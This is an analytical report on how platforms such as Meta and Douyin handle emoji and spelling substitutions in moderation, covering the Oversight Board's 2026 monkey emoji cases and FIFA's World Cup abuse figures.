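Without normalisation, searches and word counts can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. In Instagram posts from 13 fashion brands, the name "Chloé" appeared 256 times with é as one code point and 11 times with a separate accent. Two of the three programs that Di Cristofaro tested counted these as different words, so a search for one version would miss the other. The same two programs also distinguished the single character ﬁ from the letters "fi". A collection of about 200,000 words and emoji contained only 899 homoglyphs, but 765 of them came from one brand, Forever 21. Leaving them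 unnormalised would hardly change a total for the whole collection but could badly distort a comparison between brands.

Styled letters also cause trouble for people who use screen readers, which speak text aloud or send it to a braille display. Screen readers work from code points rather than the shapes on the screen, so depending on the program and the voice, they may read 𝕔𝕠𝕗𝕗𝕖𝕖 normally, skip it, or announce each letter by a long name such as "mathematical double-struck small c". In 2024, the free Windows screen reader NVDA added an option to normalise text before speaking it. This helps with styled letters but doesn't change a Cyrillic о inside an English word, which may still be mispronounced.

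## What have platforms done about substitutions?

Meta and Douyin have publicly explained how they deal with substitutions. Both look at what a post means. Meta bans no emoji outright, while Douyin also asks users to stop disguising harmless words. Both companies combine written rules with software and human reviewers. Some platforms also let users filter what they see, or warn them about posts they have written.

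### Written rules

Meta's hateful conduct policy applies to emoji without banning any of them. It prohibits attacks "in written or visual form" on people because of characteristics such as race, including comparisons of Black people to apes. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) explains that an emoji can make that comparison and that the context shows whether it does.

Meta's *Community Standards* allow the company to remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when additional context lets it reasonably understand that a post breaks a rule. Meta can therefore apply this rule to a code it has never seen before if the context makes the meaning clear, as when someone posts a row of ape emoji on a Black footballer's page. But users can't tell from the rule how much context is enough.

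Meta told the Oversight Board that it considers no emoji "inherently violating" because meanings vary between users, regions and posts. This avoids the false positives of a blanket ban and still allows narrower blocks, such as the strings of emoji that Instagram added to its comment filter in 2021. But a person or software has to examine the context every time.

A short, general rule can cover a new code without amendment, but it may also give whoever enforces it little help in telling an attack on people from an opinion about policy. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg had an AI model apply 29 versions of nine platforms' rules, dating from 2022 to 2026, to a set of test statements. The model concluded that three versions of Snapchat's ban on content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination", as well as TikTok's 2023 rule, would remove a criticism of immigration policy that Karg had written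 to be acceptable. These are a model's readings of the rules and don't show what either platform removes.

Karg also found that the written rules of X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Truth Social allow milder penalties than removal, such as a label or reduced reach. These could suit an emoji whose meaning is uncertain, because the platform wouldn't have to choose between deleting the post and doing nothing. However, many creators of harmless posts fear reduced reach.

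### Douyin's list of ordinary words

In July 2022 Douyin published a list of 50 everyday words that users had been disguising unnecessarily. According to the Chinese news site 环球网 (Huanqiu), the list included the words for "price", "cheap" and "country". Douyin told users they didn't need to write 多少米 ("how much rice") for 多少钱 ("how much money"), or G家 for 国家 (*guojia*, "country").

Douyin said that some users had mistaken normal words for banned ones partly because its rules were unclear. It promised not to review or punish ordinary uses of the listed words, only uses that were part of a violation such as false advertising or sexual content. For example, users can write 福利 ("benefits") but can't use it to advertise benefits that don't exist. Douyin added that it could still punish a post that breaks its rules if the writer substituted a word that sounds the same, a look-alike, a Latin spelling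 or an emoji.

If Douyin applies this policy as described, disguising words doesn't protect a post that breaks the rules, and other posts don't need it. Douyin's vice-president, Liang Li, made a similar argument in a statement quoted by Zhao, calling the supposed ban on the word for "money" a rumour. Li blamed "Douyin operation guides", which list many supposedly sensitive words and which people believe without question.

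Users had reasons to doubt these assurances. In the month the list came out, the author and influencer Li Shanglong reported receiving eight violation notices from Douyin in one day, each of which interrupted a live stream. The warnings concerned several word choices, according to China Media Project (2022). One streamer's account can't show how Douyin treats ordinary posts, but a creator who reads it may reasonably decide that disguising a word is safer.

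The list did not end the practice. In Zhao's collection of film recaps, creators altered 1,599 of the 90,740 words in a category labelled "State", or 1.8%. Nearly three quarters of the YouTube channels in the collection opened in 2024 or later, so many of these captions probably date from well after Douyin's announcement. There is no comparable count from before the list, so it may still have reduced alterations. Zhao doubts that teaching users about language norms could prevent algospeak, especially while government restrictions on expression remain, and argues that platforms should focus on narrowing the gap in trust.

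Weibo and Chinese regulators have treated the altered spelling itself as a problem. On 13 July 2022 the social network Weibo announced a campaign against homophones and misspelled words that spread "harmful information", according to What's on Weibo's *Weibo Vows to Crack Down on Homophones and 'Misspelled' Words*. In October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education announced a wider campaign. It covered variant and similar-sounding characters, abbreviations and obscure phrases on platforms' homepages, trending lists and recommendation pages. China Digital Times reports that many commenters blamed the censors and the platforms. Users who disguise a word because they fear the plain one will cause trouble now have reason to worry about the disguise too.

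### Meta's move from automatic removal to user reports

Meta used to have its software look for every kind of violation and remove what it found without waiting for a complaint. On 7 January 2025, it announced that it would stop doing this for less severe violations. Its software can still detect possible hate speech, but Meta told the Oversight Board that removals now depend on reports from users or from "Trusted Partners", outside organisations with a direct channel to the company. Meta still uses the automatic approach for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud.

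Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the old filters took down a lot of content they shouldn't have. He announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything, and acknowledged that it would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

Both parts of the change make posts with substitutions more likely to stay up. When a platform waits for reports, coded posts can stay up because readers may not recognise them or want to report them. The higher threshold especially affects disguised posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter removes any post that scores at least 80 out of 100. A plain insult scores 97, and the same insult with an emoji in place of the group's name scores 85, so the filter removes both. If the platform raises the threshold to 95, the emoji version stays up. Meta also told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit hate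 to avoid wrongful removals, and that this was particularly relevant to emoji because their meanings depend so much on context.

Meta may still remove hate speech proactively in countries in crisis or with prolonged instability. It can also use its automated tools against high-risk trends or for purposes such as stopping voter suppression. In April 2026 Meta added that it may search for hateful comments before anyone reports them during events such as the football World Cup, when abuse rises sharply. It said this work includes monitoring for emoji used to target people, and promised to later tell the Board how its measures for the 2026 tournament had worked.

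These exceptions work reasonably well against the abuse of footballers, since Meta knows the date of a final in advance, but they are less useful for someone who receives the same emoji on a day with no major event.

Reactions to the change reflect the two kinds of error. Fortune (2025) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who worked on online harassment, was more worried about this change than about the end of Meta's fact-checking programme, which received most of the attention. He objected that Meta would wait for reports of bullying and harassment instead of enforcing its rules proactively. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, condemned Meta's simultaneous decision to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech, but thought that relying less on automated flags should, in theory, reduce censorship. The change could help creators who write "le dollar bean" for fear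 of a filter, but it could also leave racist comments online.

### Language models as a second opinion

Since the announcement, Meta has used large language models more widely in moderation. It told the Oversight Board that it uses them alongside its existing classifiers, mainly to recheck content already flagged for removal.

The language models review only posts that a classifier has already flagged, which limits what they can do about substitutions. They can prevent a wrongful removal when a classifier flags a harmless joke because it contains a clown emoji, but a post with a hateful emoji never reaches them if the classifier misses it. As Meta describes it, this check mainly reduces false positives and does little for recall. Meta did not use the models in its review of the two monkey emoji posts that the Board examined.

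In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a larger role for newer AI systems in moderation. The company said these systems can adapt to code words, emoji meanings and slang that change over time or vary by region, in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Meta plans to introduce the new systems over several years and to deploy each one only after it has consistently outperformed the current methods.

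The evidence Meta published with the announcement does not test the claim about emoji. Meta's example of detecting such "nuances" is a fake website for a sporting goods shop, which the AI identified from its real logo, unusually low prices and suspicious address. Recognising a fraudulent shop is useful, but it is a different task from deciding whether 🧃 means juice.

Meta's test for new systems may also be weak at catching mistakes with coded emoji. Before a system makes real decisions, the company compares its judgements with those of its most experienced reviewers. These reviewers may know a code that ordinary ones miss, but if they don't, a system that misses the code will appear correct. Errors could then spread, because Meta plans to train its older classifiers partly on content that the newer AI has acted on.

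The claim is still plausible, since current language models are much stronger than those in the published tests of emoji-based hate. But Meta has not published the figures that would confirm it, such as how many hateful posts with emoji its systems find and how many harmless ones they flag.

### What the companies have measured

Meta does publish statistics on enforcement, but none of these figures separates emoji or altered spellings from other content.

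| Period | Meta's figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | One or two in every ten | Actions against content that may have been mistakes |
| Late 2025 | Less than 0.1% | All content posted that Meta wrongly removed |
| 2025 | No increase | Prevalence of hateful conduct |
| End of June 2026 | About 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Enforcement precision |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first figure and also reports that the company halved its mistakes while the prevalence of most kinds of violation hardly changed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the last figure. A precision of 91% means about nine in every hundred enforcement actions were wrong. If Meta calculated the two figures in similar ways, it now makes fewer mistakes per action than before the change.

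The late 2025 figure looks much better because it has a different base. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) compares wrongful removals with everything people posted, hundreds of billions of items in a quarter. Since 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million, "less than 0.1%" could still be a very large number of posts. The same report mentions a software bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

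Precision can't show how many disguised posts Meta misses. Prevalence, which estimates how often people see content that breaks the rules, is more relevant because it is based on checking a sample of what they view. But whoever labels the sample has to recognise the code. Meta is also starting to use AI for this labelling, so posts using a code that its AI doesn't recognise could be neither removed nor counted.

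Meta was responding to new criticism when it said that hateful conduct did not become more prevalent in 2025. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) describes a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that threats against American lawmakers, as well as racist and gendered abuse, had risen after the policy change. Both findings could be correct, because the campaign group studied abuse of politicians, and a surge against a few people might not noticeably affect a platform-wide average. Meta also relaxed its rules on hate in January 2025, and posts that the new rules permit don't count as violations, even if their targets find them offensive.

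In August 2026, Douyin said it had upgraded its large-model detection to deal with tactics including "symbol variants", according to 金羊网's *抖音公告：有账号塑造“单亲妈妈交友”人设* (2026), a Chinese news report. The following month, it announced action against users who used coded words and similar-sounding spellings to direct customers to illegal sales elsewhere. 凤凰网's *抖音公告：下架、禁言、封禁* (2026) gives some of the results for the previous month. Douyin acted against 5,368 accounts for promoting tobacco and withdrew live-streaming rights from 1,450 streamers whose broadcasts involved harm to wildlife. It said some of these streamers had used coded language or switched the picture to avoid moderation.

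Those figures show that Douyin punishes many accounts for these offences, but they don't measure how well it detects altered words. They combine disguised and undisguised violations and leave out any violations Douyin missed. Douyin also credited its results to a mix of models, staff, patrols and user reports, so the models may have found only some of the accounts.

TikTok, whose keyword lists include disguised words, reported that it had reinstated fewer than 5% of the videos it removed between October and December 2025 (TikTok, 2026). The share reinstated is a minimum estimate of wrongful removals, because some users don't appeal and TikTok may reject valid appeals. Like Meta's precision figure, it doesn't measure how many violating posts moderation missed.

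### Human reviewers

Meta gives its reviewers a list of common emoji and their possible meanings, including the monkey and the banana, which can both express a racist comparison. The list is only a guide, and the Oversight Board reports that reviewers must always consider the full context. For a comment on a video, that means looking at the picture, the caption, any text on the screen, the original post and related comments. Meta says it audits every review team weekly, retrains reviewers regularly and holds sessions where they can ask about policy details.

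This is the right way to read an ambiguous emoji, but it is slow. A reviewer can recognise a plain slur in a second or two, but may have to watch the whole video and read the replies to interpret an emoji. Reviewers can still make the wrong decision under this guidance, as they did when they left up both of the monkey emoji posts.

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta plans to rely more on AI and less on outside firms, such as Accenture, whose staff review posts. Meta says people will still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Judging a comment with one ambiguous emoji may be complex, but it is rarely that consequential, so software will probably decide more of these cases.

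### Warnings to the writer

Platforms can also ask users to reconsider what they have written. Instagram may notify users that it has flagged their comment or post and offer to let them delete it. Meta told the Board that it keeps the relevant data for no more than 30 days, so it is not known whether the person who posted the monkey emoji in the Irish case received such a notice.

Warnings are most promising when the writer meant no harm or posted in anger. They place no burden on readers and leave the decision to the writer. A person who chose an emoji to insult someone can ignore the warning, or learn that the software detected the disguise. On Roblox, where the chat filter shows users which words it has masked, some people responded by sending altered versions until one got through.

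When Douyin published its list in 2022, it said it would do more to alert users to non-standard wording, according to 环球网. Such an alert could reassure someone who has written G家 that 国家 is allowed. But creators already treat platform notices as clues to what the software flags, so a vague alert might prompt them to invent another disguise.

### Filters that users set

Instagram users can set up filters to block comments containing particular words, phrases or emoji. They can also deal with unwanted comments, or block the accounts that posted them, several at a time.

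X lets users mute words, hashtags and emoji. YouTube channel owners can list words to block in comments, and Twitch streamers can add blocked terms to the platform's automatic filter. Discord lets the people who run a server write patterns as well as keywords. In a pattern, a full stop can stand for any character, so "c.ffee" matches "coffee" and "cоffee" with a Cyrillic о, but not "kawfee" or ☕.

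A personal filter can be much stricter than one for a whole platform. A footballer who blocks the monkey emoji on their own page may lose a few friendly comments, including some from fans condemning the abuse, and can decide to accept that loss. The filter also works immediately and doesn't depend on a moderator understanding the insult.

Comment filters that users maintain themselves leave the work to the person under attack. A footballer, for example, has to know which emoji people use as insults, add each one, and update the list when abusers change to another. People often learn a new code by receiving it, so they may add it to the filter only after the harm is done. Hiding a comment also doesn't remove the sender's account or stop the sender from abusing someone else.

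Filters help even less when people are insulted as members of a group. The Irish comment appeared under another user's video, where only that user could have set a comment filter. Other Black readers could report the comment but not filter it out.

Meta allows athletes enrolled as "managed partners" to name representatives, such as a club, manager or federation, who can report abuse through a dedicated support channel. This spares players from reading every message themselves, and a representative who handles many reports may recognise a new code sooner than a moderator would. Most users don't have this help, so an amateur player or a teenager who receives the same emoji has to find and report the comments or hope that someone else does.

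## What did the Oversight Board find in its monkey emoji cases?

On 10 February 2026, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used monkey emoji to refer to Black people. Meta had already removed both posts and accepted that they broke its rules, so the ruling is useful mainly because Meta had to explain how the posts got past its software and staff.

The Board hears appeals from users whose posts Meta has removed and from users who reported a post that Meta left up. Meta can also refer cases to it. A panel of five members decides each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the decision. Meta must obey a ruling about a particular post. It must also respond to the Board's recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

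### The video and the comment

Both posts date from May 2025. The Brazilian one was a short Facebook video showing a scene from *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. On-screen text labelled one man "Barcelona" and the other "Real Madrid", and mentioned boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was just a monkey emoji. The video had over 22,000 views, and 12 people reported it.

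The Irish post was an Instagram comment under a video by a user who had seen teenagers shout a racist slur at a Black woman in the street and urged people to speak up against racism. The commenter rejected this message, hoped the situation would "blow up", and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the", followed by monkey emoji and then laughing and praying emoji. Sixty-two people reported the comment.

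The comment is emoji substitution in the strict sense, because the monkey emoji appear where a reader expects a word for people. The emoji in the video replaces no word, and the scene really is about a monkey. To see the insult, a viewer has to connect the clubs' names with young Brazilian players, know that many of those players are Black, and know that football fans have often compared them to monkeys. The Board mentions Vinícius Júnior of Real Madrid, whose experiences led the state of Rio de Janeiro to pass a law in 2023 requiring matches to be interrupted or even ended after a racist act.

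Meta's specialists eventually read the video as a comment on how European clubs recruit, with the monkey representing the players. Someone could conceivably have made the same joke to criticise the clubs for treating teenagers as property. The Board doesn't discuss that possibility and calls the violation clear in both cases, though it is much clearer in the comment.

### How both posts stayed up

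The table follows each post through Meta's system.

| Stage | Brazilian video | Irish comment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Picked it out as a possible violation, then judged it acceptable | Picked it out as a possible violation, but could not confidently tell that it was in English and took no action |
| User reports | Meta did not prioritise them for human review | Meta did not prioritise them for human review |
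| Appeal to Meta | A human reviewer left the video up | A human reviewer left the comment up |
| Appeal to the Board | Meta removed the video in July 2025, after the Board chose the case | Meta removed the comment in July 2025, after the Board chose the case |

The classifier detected both posts despite the emoji but did not act on either. Its trouble with the Irish comment was similar to Twitter's with tweets containing homoglyphs, many of which Twitter labelled as Czech. A comment full of emoji gives language software fewer words to work with, which may be the reason here too, but the ruling doesn't give a cause.

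The handling of the reports is more worrying. Four months earlier, Meta had begun to rely on such reports before removing most hate speech. In the Irish case, 62 people reported the comment, but their reports still didn't move it to the front of the queue.

Meta told the Board that a fault in its tools had prevented proper translation of the Brazilian video and sent it for initial assessment to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. It is unclear how this fits with the statement that Meta did not prioritise the video for human review. Meta says it has since fixed the fault. It also blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and staff who misapplied its guidance on visual signs such as emoji, and said it had coached the reviewers.

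Only some of these failures are specific to emoji. A reviewer who can't read Portuguese may misjudge any Brazilian post, and a classifier that can't identify English may miss abuse written entirely in words. The failures on appeal are harder to excuse. In guidance that covers the monkey emoji, Meta tells reviewers to look at the original post. That should have been enough for them to recognize the emoji's meaning under a video condemning a racist attack.

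The two cases show that several checks can fail on the same post, even with an emoji whose racist meaning is widely known. Both posts stayed up for roughly two months and would presumably have stayed up longer without the Board, because Meta had already rejected the appeals. The cases can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, since the Board chose them from appeals by users who thought Meta had decided wrongly.

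### Was removal justified?

The Board found that both posts broke Meta's hateful conduct policy because they compared Black people to apes, which the policy gives as an example of what it bans.

The Board then asked whether removing them was compatible with freedom of expression. It uses a three-part test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that limits how states may restrict speech. The treaty doesn't bind companies, but Meta has committed itself to United Nations principles on business and human rights, and the Board uses the test to interpret that commitment.

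Legality requires a rule to be clear enough for people to know what they may write, and to limit the discretion of those enforcing it. The Board found the rule clear in these cases because its public text names the comparison to apes. The Board also pointed to Meta's internal list of emoji, although that list helps reviewers more than users, who don't see it.

A restriction also needs a legitimate aim. The Board accepted that protecting other people's rights to equality and freedom from discrimination was one.

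To be necessary and proportionate, a restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would work, so the Board considered labels, warning screens and limits on how widely the posts could spread. It decided that none would protect adequately against such content, but it cited no evidence on how well these measures work. It relied instead on the seriousness of the posts, which it said incited discrimination and hostility.

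That description suits the Irish comment, whose writer looked forward to "fun" in the street under a video about harassment in the street. It hardly fits the Brazilian video. The Board says the video incited "likely and imminent" discrimination and hostile action, but its evidence is the number of views and the general level of racism in football. The Board quotes guidance from a UN committee that tells states to consider the speaker's intention and the risk that the speech will lead to the conduct it incites, but it says little about either for the video. Removal can still be justified without incitement, because a dehumanising comparison breaks Meta's rule whether or not anyone acts on it.

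### What people use the monkey emoji for

As part of its research, the Board looked at the 150 public posts with the monkey emoji that had attracted the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram between October 2024 and October 2025. Most often, the emoji accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In discussions of Black people, it had at least three uses:

- comparing Black people to animals;
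- pointing out or condemning racism;
- joking or referring to oneself, in posts by people who appeared to be Black, though the Board could not verify this.

Many of the posts about football used the monkey emoji to dehumanise players, often specific individuals. Fewer discussed or condemned the racism that players face.

The Board doesn't say how many posts used the emoji in each of these ways, and the sample couldn't have given a reliable count for all posts. The most popular posts are unlikely to resemble a typical comment under a player's photograph, where much of the abuse appears. The sample may also be missing posts that Meta had already removed. But 150 posts are enough to show that people use the same emoji in harmless, hateful and anti-racist ways, and that the mix changes with the subject.

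This is why the Board did not ask for a ban on the emoji, which would remove many animal videos and posts by people describing the abuse they had received. The Board treats emoji like words that can be hateful or harmless, and says that moderators have to read them in context. It thought Meta's guidance to reviewers was right about this but objected that they had applied it badly. Experts the Board consulted in October 2025 thought language models were promising for coded language but also wanted people to judge the meaning.

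People must know the context to apply a rule that depends on it. The Board drew on reports of rising racism against people of African descent in Ireland for the Irish case, and on the history of monkey chants at matches for the Brazilian one. It also commissioned outside research. It received nine public comments that met its conditions, eight from North America and one from the Middle East or North Africa, so none came from Brazil or Ireland.

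For less certain cases, the Board encouraged Meta to keep exploring milder measures, such as prompts that let people reconsider what they have posted. It repeated an earlier recommendation for such a prompt.

### Three recommendations and Meta's replies

For each new recommendation, the Board stated what Meta would have to do before the Board considered it implemented. Meta replied in April 2026.

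| Recommendation | The Board's test | Meta's label | Meta's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the training data for hateful conduct and keep adding emoji examples in all languages | Detailed results of the first audit, with the improvements that will follow | "Implementing in Full" | To consider sharing insights about the data in a confidential update |
| Coordinate existing measures against hateful campaigns, including those whose targets nobody names | Updated enforcement practices | "Work Meta Already Does" | No further updates |
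| Monitor hateful emoji before, during and just after major sporting events | Evidence that Meta used its risk evaluations and protective measures | "Implementing in Full" | To continue monitoring and report on the 2026 World Cup |

Meta labels its response on training data "Implementing in Full", but it commits to much less than the Board asked for. It describes what it already does, including frequent updates and checks on precision, without committing to an audit. It also says it "will consider how to share relevant insights" with the Board, but the public won't see them even if it does.

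The existing work also doesn't resolve the Board's concern. Meta had told the Board that its training data contained emoji used in potentially hateful ways, yet its classifiers failed to detect hateful uses of the monkey emoji, one of the best-known examples. Checks on precision can't reveal such misses. The data also draw on user reports, so a code that readers don't recognise or don't object to may take a long time to appear in them. An audit could look for those gaps in each language.

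Meta clearly stated that it was refusing the Board's recommendation on campaigns, which called for a single framework covering both harassment of individuals and attacks on groups, so that people would be protected even if a campaign only implied who they were. Meta pointed to its separate rules on hateful conduct and bullying and to its powers against mass harassment, but acknowledged that its policies don't explicitly mention "campaigns". Most of the mass harassment powers it lists concern a targeted individual, such as someone receiving abuse in a private inbox. A monkey emoji aimed at Black people in general falls under the hateful conduct rule, but Meta may then judge each post separately and miss that hundreds of accounts are doing the same thing.

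Meta's reply on sporting events comes closest to what the Board asked for. Besides promising monitoring, Meta said it sets up a working group before each major event to protect the accounts of athletes and federations, and reviews the results afterwards. It said staff "may" look for abuse before anyone reports it, which leaves the decision to their discretion. In its reply, Meta didn't mention the Board's suggestion of a faster route for appeals connected to an event.

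Meta said it would act on content identical to the Brazilian video and posted in the same context, where technically and operationally possible. The ruling could therefore directly affect a few other posts, but not a new video with the same joke, since it would not be identical.

### The 2026 World Cup

The men's World Cup began on 11 June 2026, two months after Meta's reply. FIFA ran a Social Media Protection Service, which uses software and human reviewers to find abuse aimed at players, coaches and officials. It published the final figures on 9 October. Of the 1,606 people monitored, 812 received at least one abusive message, according to Ammon News' *More than half of monitored players and officials received abusive messages* (2026), a Reuters report. The service analysed 17.1 million posts and comments, and human reviewers confirmed about 240,000 as abusive. FIFA reported these to the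 platforms, according to LAOLA1's *Über die Hälfte der WM-Akteure wurde über Social Media beleidigt* (2026).

Racism made up 12% of this abuse, or roughly 29,000 posts. Reuters also gives a figure of 20%, which excludes "general abuse" that isn't directed at any characteristic. Anadolu Ajansı's *FIFA'dan Dünya Ruh Sağlığı Günü kapsamında sosyal medyada ırkçılık raporu* omits this exclusion and describes a fifth of all the abusive comments as racist, which would be about 48,000.

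One person received more than 10,000 abusive posts, 40% of them racist. Those posts, at least 4,000 in number, made up about one in seven of all the racist posts FIFA confirmed. FIFA's service referred 786 accounts to law enforcement.

A separate tool checked 60.7 million comments on the official channels of FIFA and its member associations and hid 9.2 million. The hidden comments include spam, so they can't be added to the abuse figures. LAOLA1 mixes the two counts by presenting the 812 people as the targets among about 60 million comments.

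None of these figures separates emoji from words. FIFA's categories describe the subject of the abuse, such as racism, sexism or threats of violence, so a row of monkeys and a written slur would presumably both count as racism. The figures therefore can't show whether emoji now make up more or less of the racist abuse than the 29% that the English players' union found in 2020.

### Why 2022 is a poor comparison

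In July, FIFA (2026) compared over 200,000 reported posts from the 2026 men's World Cup with 19,600 from the previous one, in Qatar in 2022. The comparison appears to show a large increase in abuse. The 2022 column below comes from FIFA's account of the Qatar tournament.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 32 | 48 |
| Players, coaches and officials covered | 993 | 1,606 |
| Posts and comments analysed | Over 20 million | 17.1 million |
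| Sent to human reviewers | 433,696 | About 477,000 |
| Confirmed as abusive | 19,636 | About 240,000 |
| Share of reviewed posts confirmed | 4.5% | 50% |
| Racism as a share of confirmed abuse | 10.7% | 12% |

The larger tournament explains only a little of the increase, since FIFA covered about 60% more people but confirmed twelve times as much abuse. The row on human review shows that reviewers received a similar number of posts at both tournaments, but rejected more than 95% of them in 2022 and only about half in 2026. This could be because the software had become much better at choosing posts, reviewers were applying a broader definition of abuse, people really were posting far more of it, or all three. In its report on the group stage, FIFA (2026) acknowledged that technical improvements had contributed to the increase.

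Suppose the software found 10% of the abuse in 2022 and 60% in 2026 (these numbers are invented). The count would rise sixfold even if people posted the same amount of abuse in both years.

FIFA was more confident about racism, which it said had become more offensive and made up a larger share of abuse. A share is a more reliable measure than a raw count if the software improved equally for every kind of abuse. But if the newer software detected racist emoji that the older version missed, for example, the racist share would rise even if what people wrote had not changed. The share also rose by only 1.3 percentage points over the whole tournament, and the one heavily targeted person could account for much of that. Without the posts targeting that person, the racist share would be about 11%.

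The platforms also changed between the tournaments. Meta's decision in January 2025 to wait for reports before acting on most hate speech could have left more abuse online for FIFA to find. Any extra monitoring by Meta during the 2026 tournament would have left less, if it removed posts before FIFA's service detected them.

FIFA's baseline for the 2022 tournament is also uncertain. In July it said its service had removed 470,000 harmful posts and comments there, but it had earlier reported 286,895 hidden comments. The two figures may count different things. FIFA used the higher one to calculate a 14-fold increase, which would have been about 24-fold with the lower one.

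A fair comparison would require running the 2026 software on saved posts from 2022 and having the same reviewers judge both sets by the same definition. It would also have to account for posts that platforms deleted before FIFA could collect them.

FIFA's total also doesn't show whether Meta kept its promise to monitor emoji, because it combines several platforms and leaves out how many posts Meta removed, how quickly, and whether anyone had to report them first. Meta could answer those questions in the update it has promised the Board, ideally with separate figures for posts containing emoji. Even fast removal would only partly help players. During the tournament, the international players' union FIFPRO called for more action because monitoring and reporting alone "cannot change behavior or prevent harm", according to the Associated Press' *FIFPro union says players at World Cup need more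 protection* (2026).
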